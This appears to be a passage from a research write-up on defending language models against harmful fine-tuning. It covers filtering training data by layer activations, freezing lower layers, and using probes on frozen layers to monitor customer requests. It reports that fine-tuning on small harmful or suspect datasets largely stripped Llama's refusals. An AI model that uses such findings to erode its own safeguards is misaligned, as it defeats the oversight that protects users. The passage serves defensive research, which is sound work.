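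A developer can also screen the data before training by using layers that respond to harmful content. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes a method that ranks training examples by their activations in these layers and flags those that resemble unsafe examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 most suspect examples from the Alpaca dataset raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.5% to 39%. Screening and freezing could work together, since removing suspect examples makes the remaining data more likely to stay within the range where freezing works.

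### Identical layers can support different behaviour

In the Llama runs with layers 0 to 17 frozen, those layers kept their original weights and produced exactly the same activations as the original model when given the same tokens, so their geometry, readout and function were unchanged. Yet after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model had almost stopped refusing harmful requests.

So even proof that the first 18 layers are unchanged wouldn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

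Freezing layers is more useful for monitoring requests than for preserving refusal. When Lee and colleagues let every layer change, probes trained on the original model often still ranked inputs well, but their old thresholds no longer worked. A probe on a frozen lower layer would keep both its ranking and its threshold. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could therefore freeze the lower layers and block the requests the probe flags, instead of relying on the model to refuse them. The probe would be no more accurate than it was on the original model, and the company would have to run it outside the customer's control.
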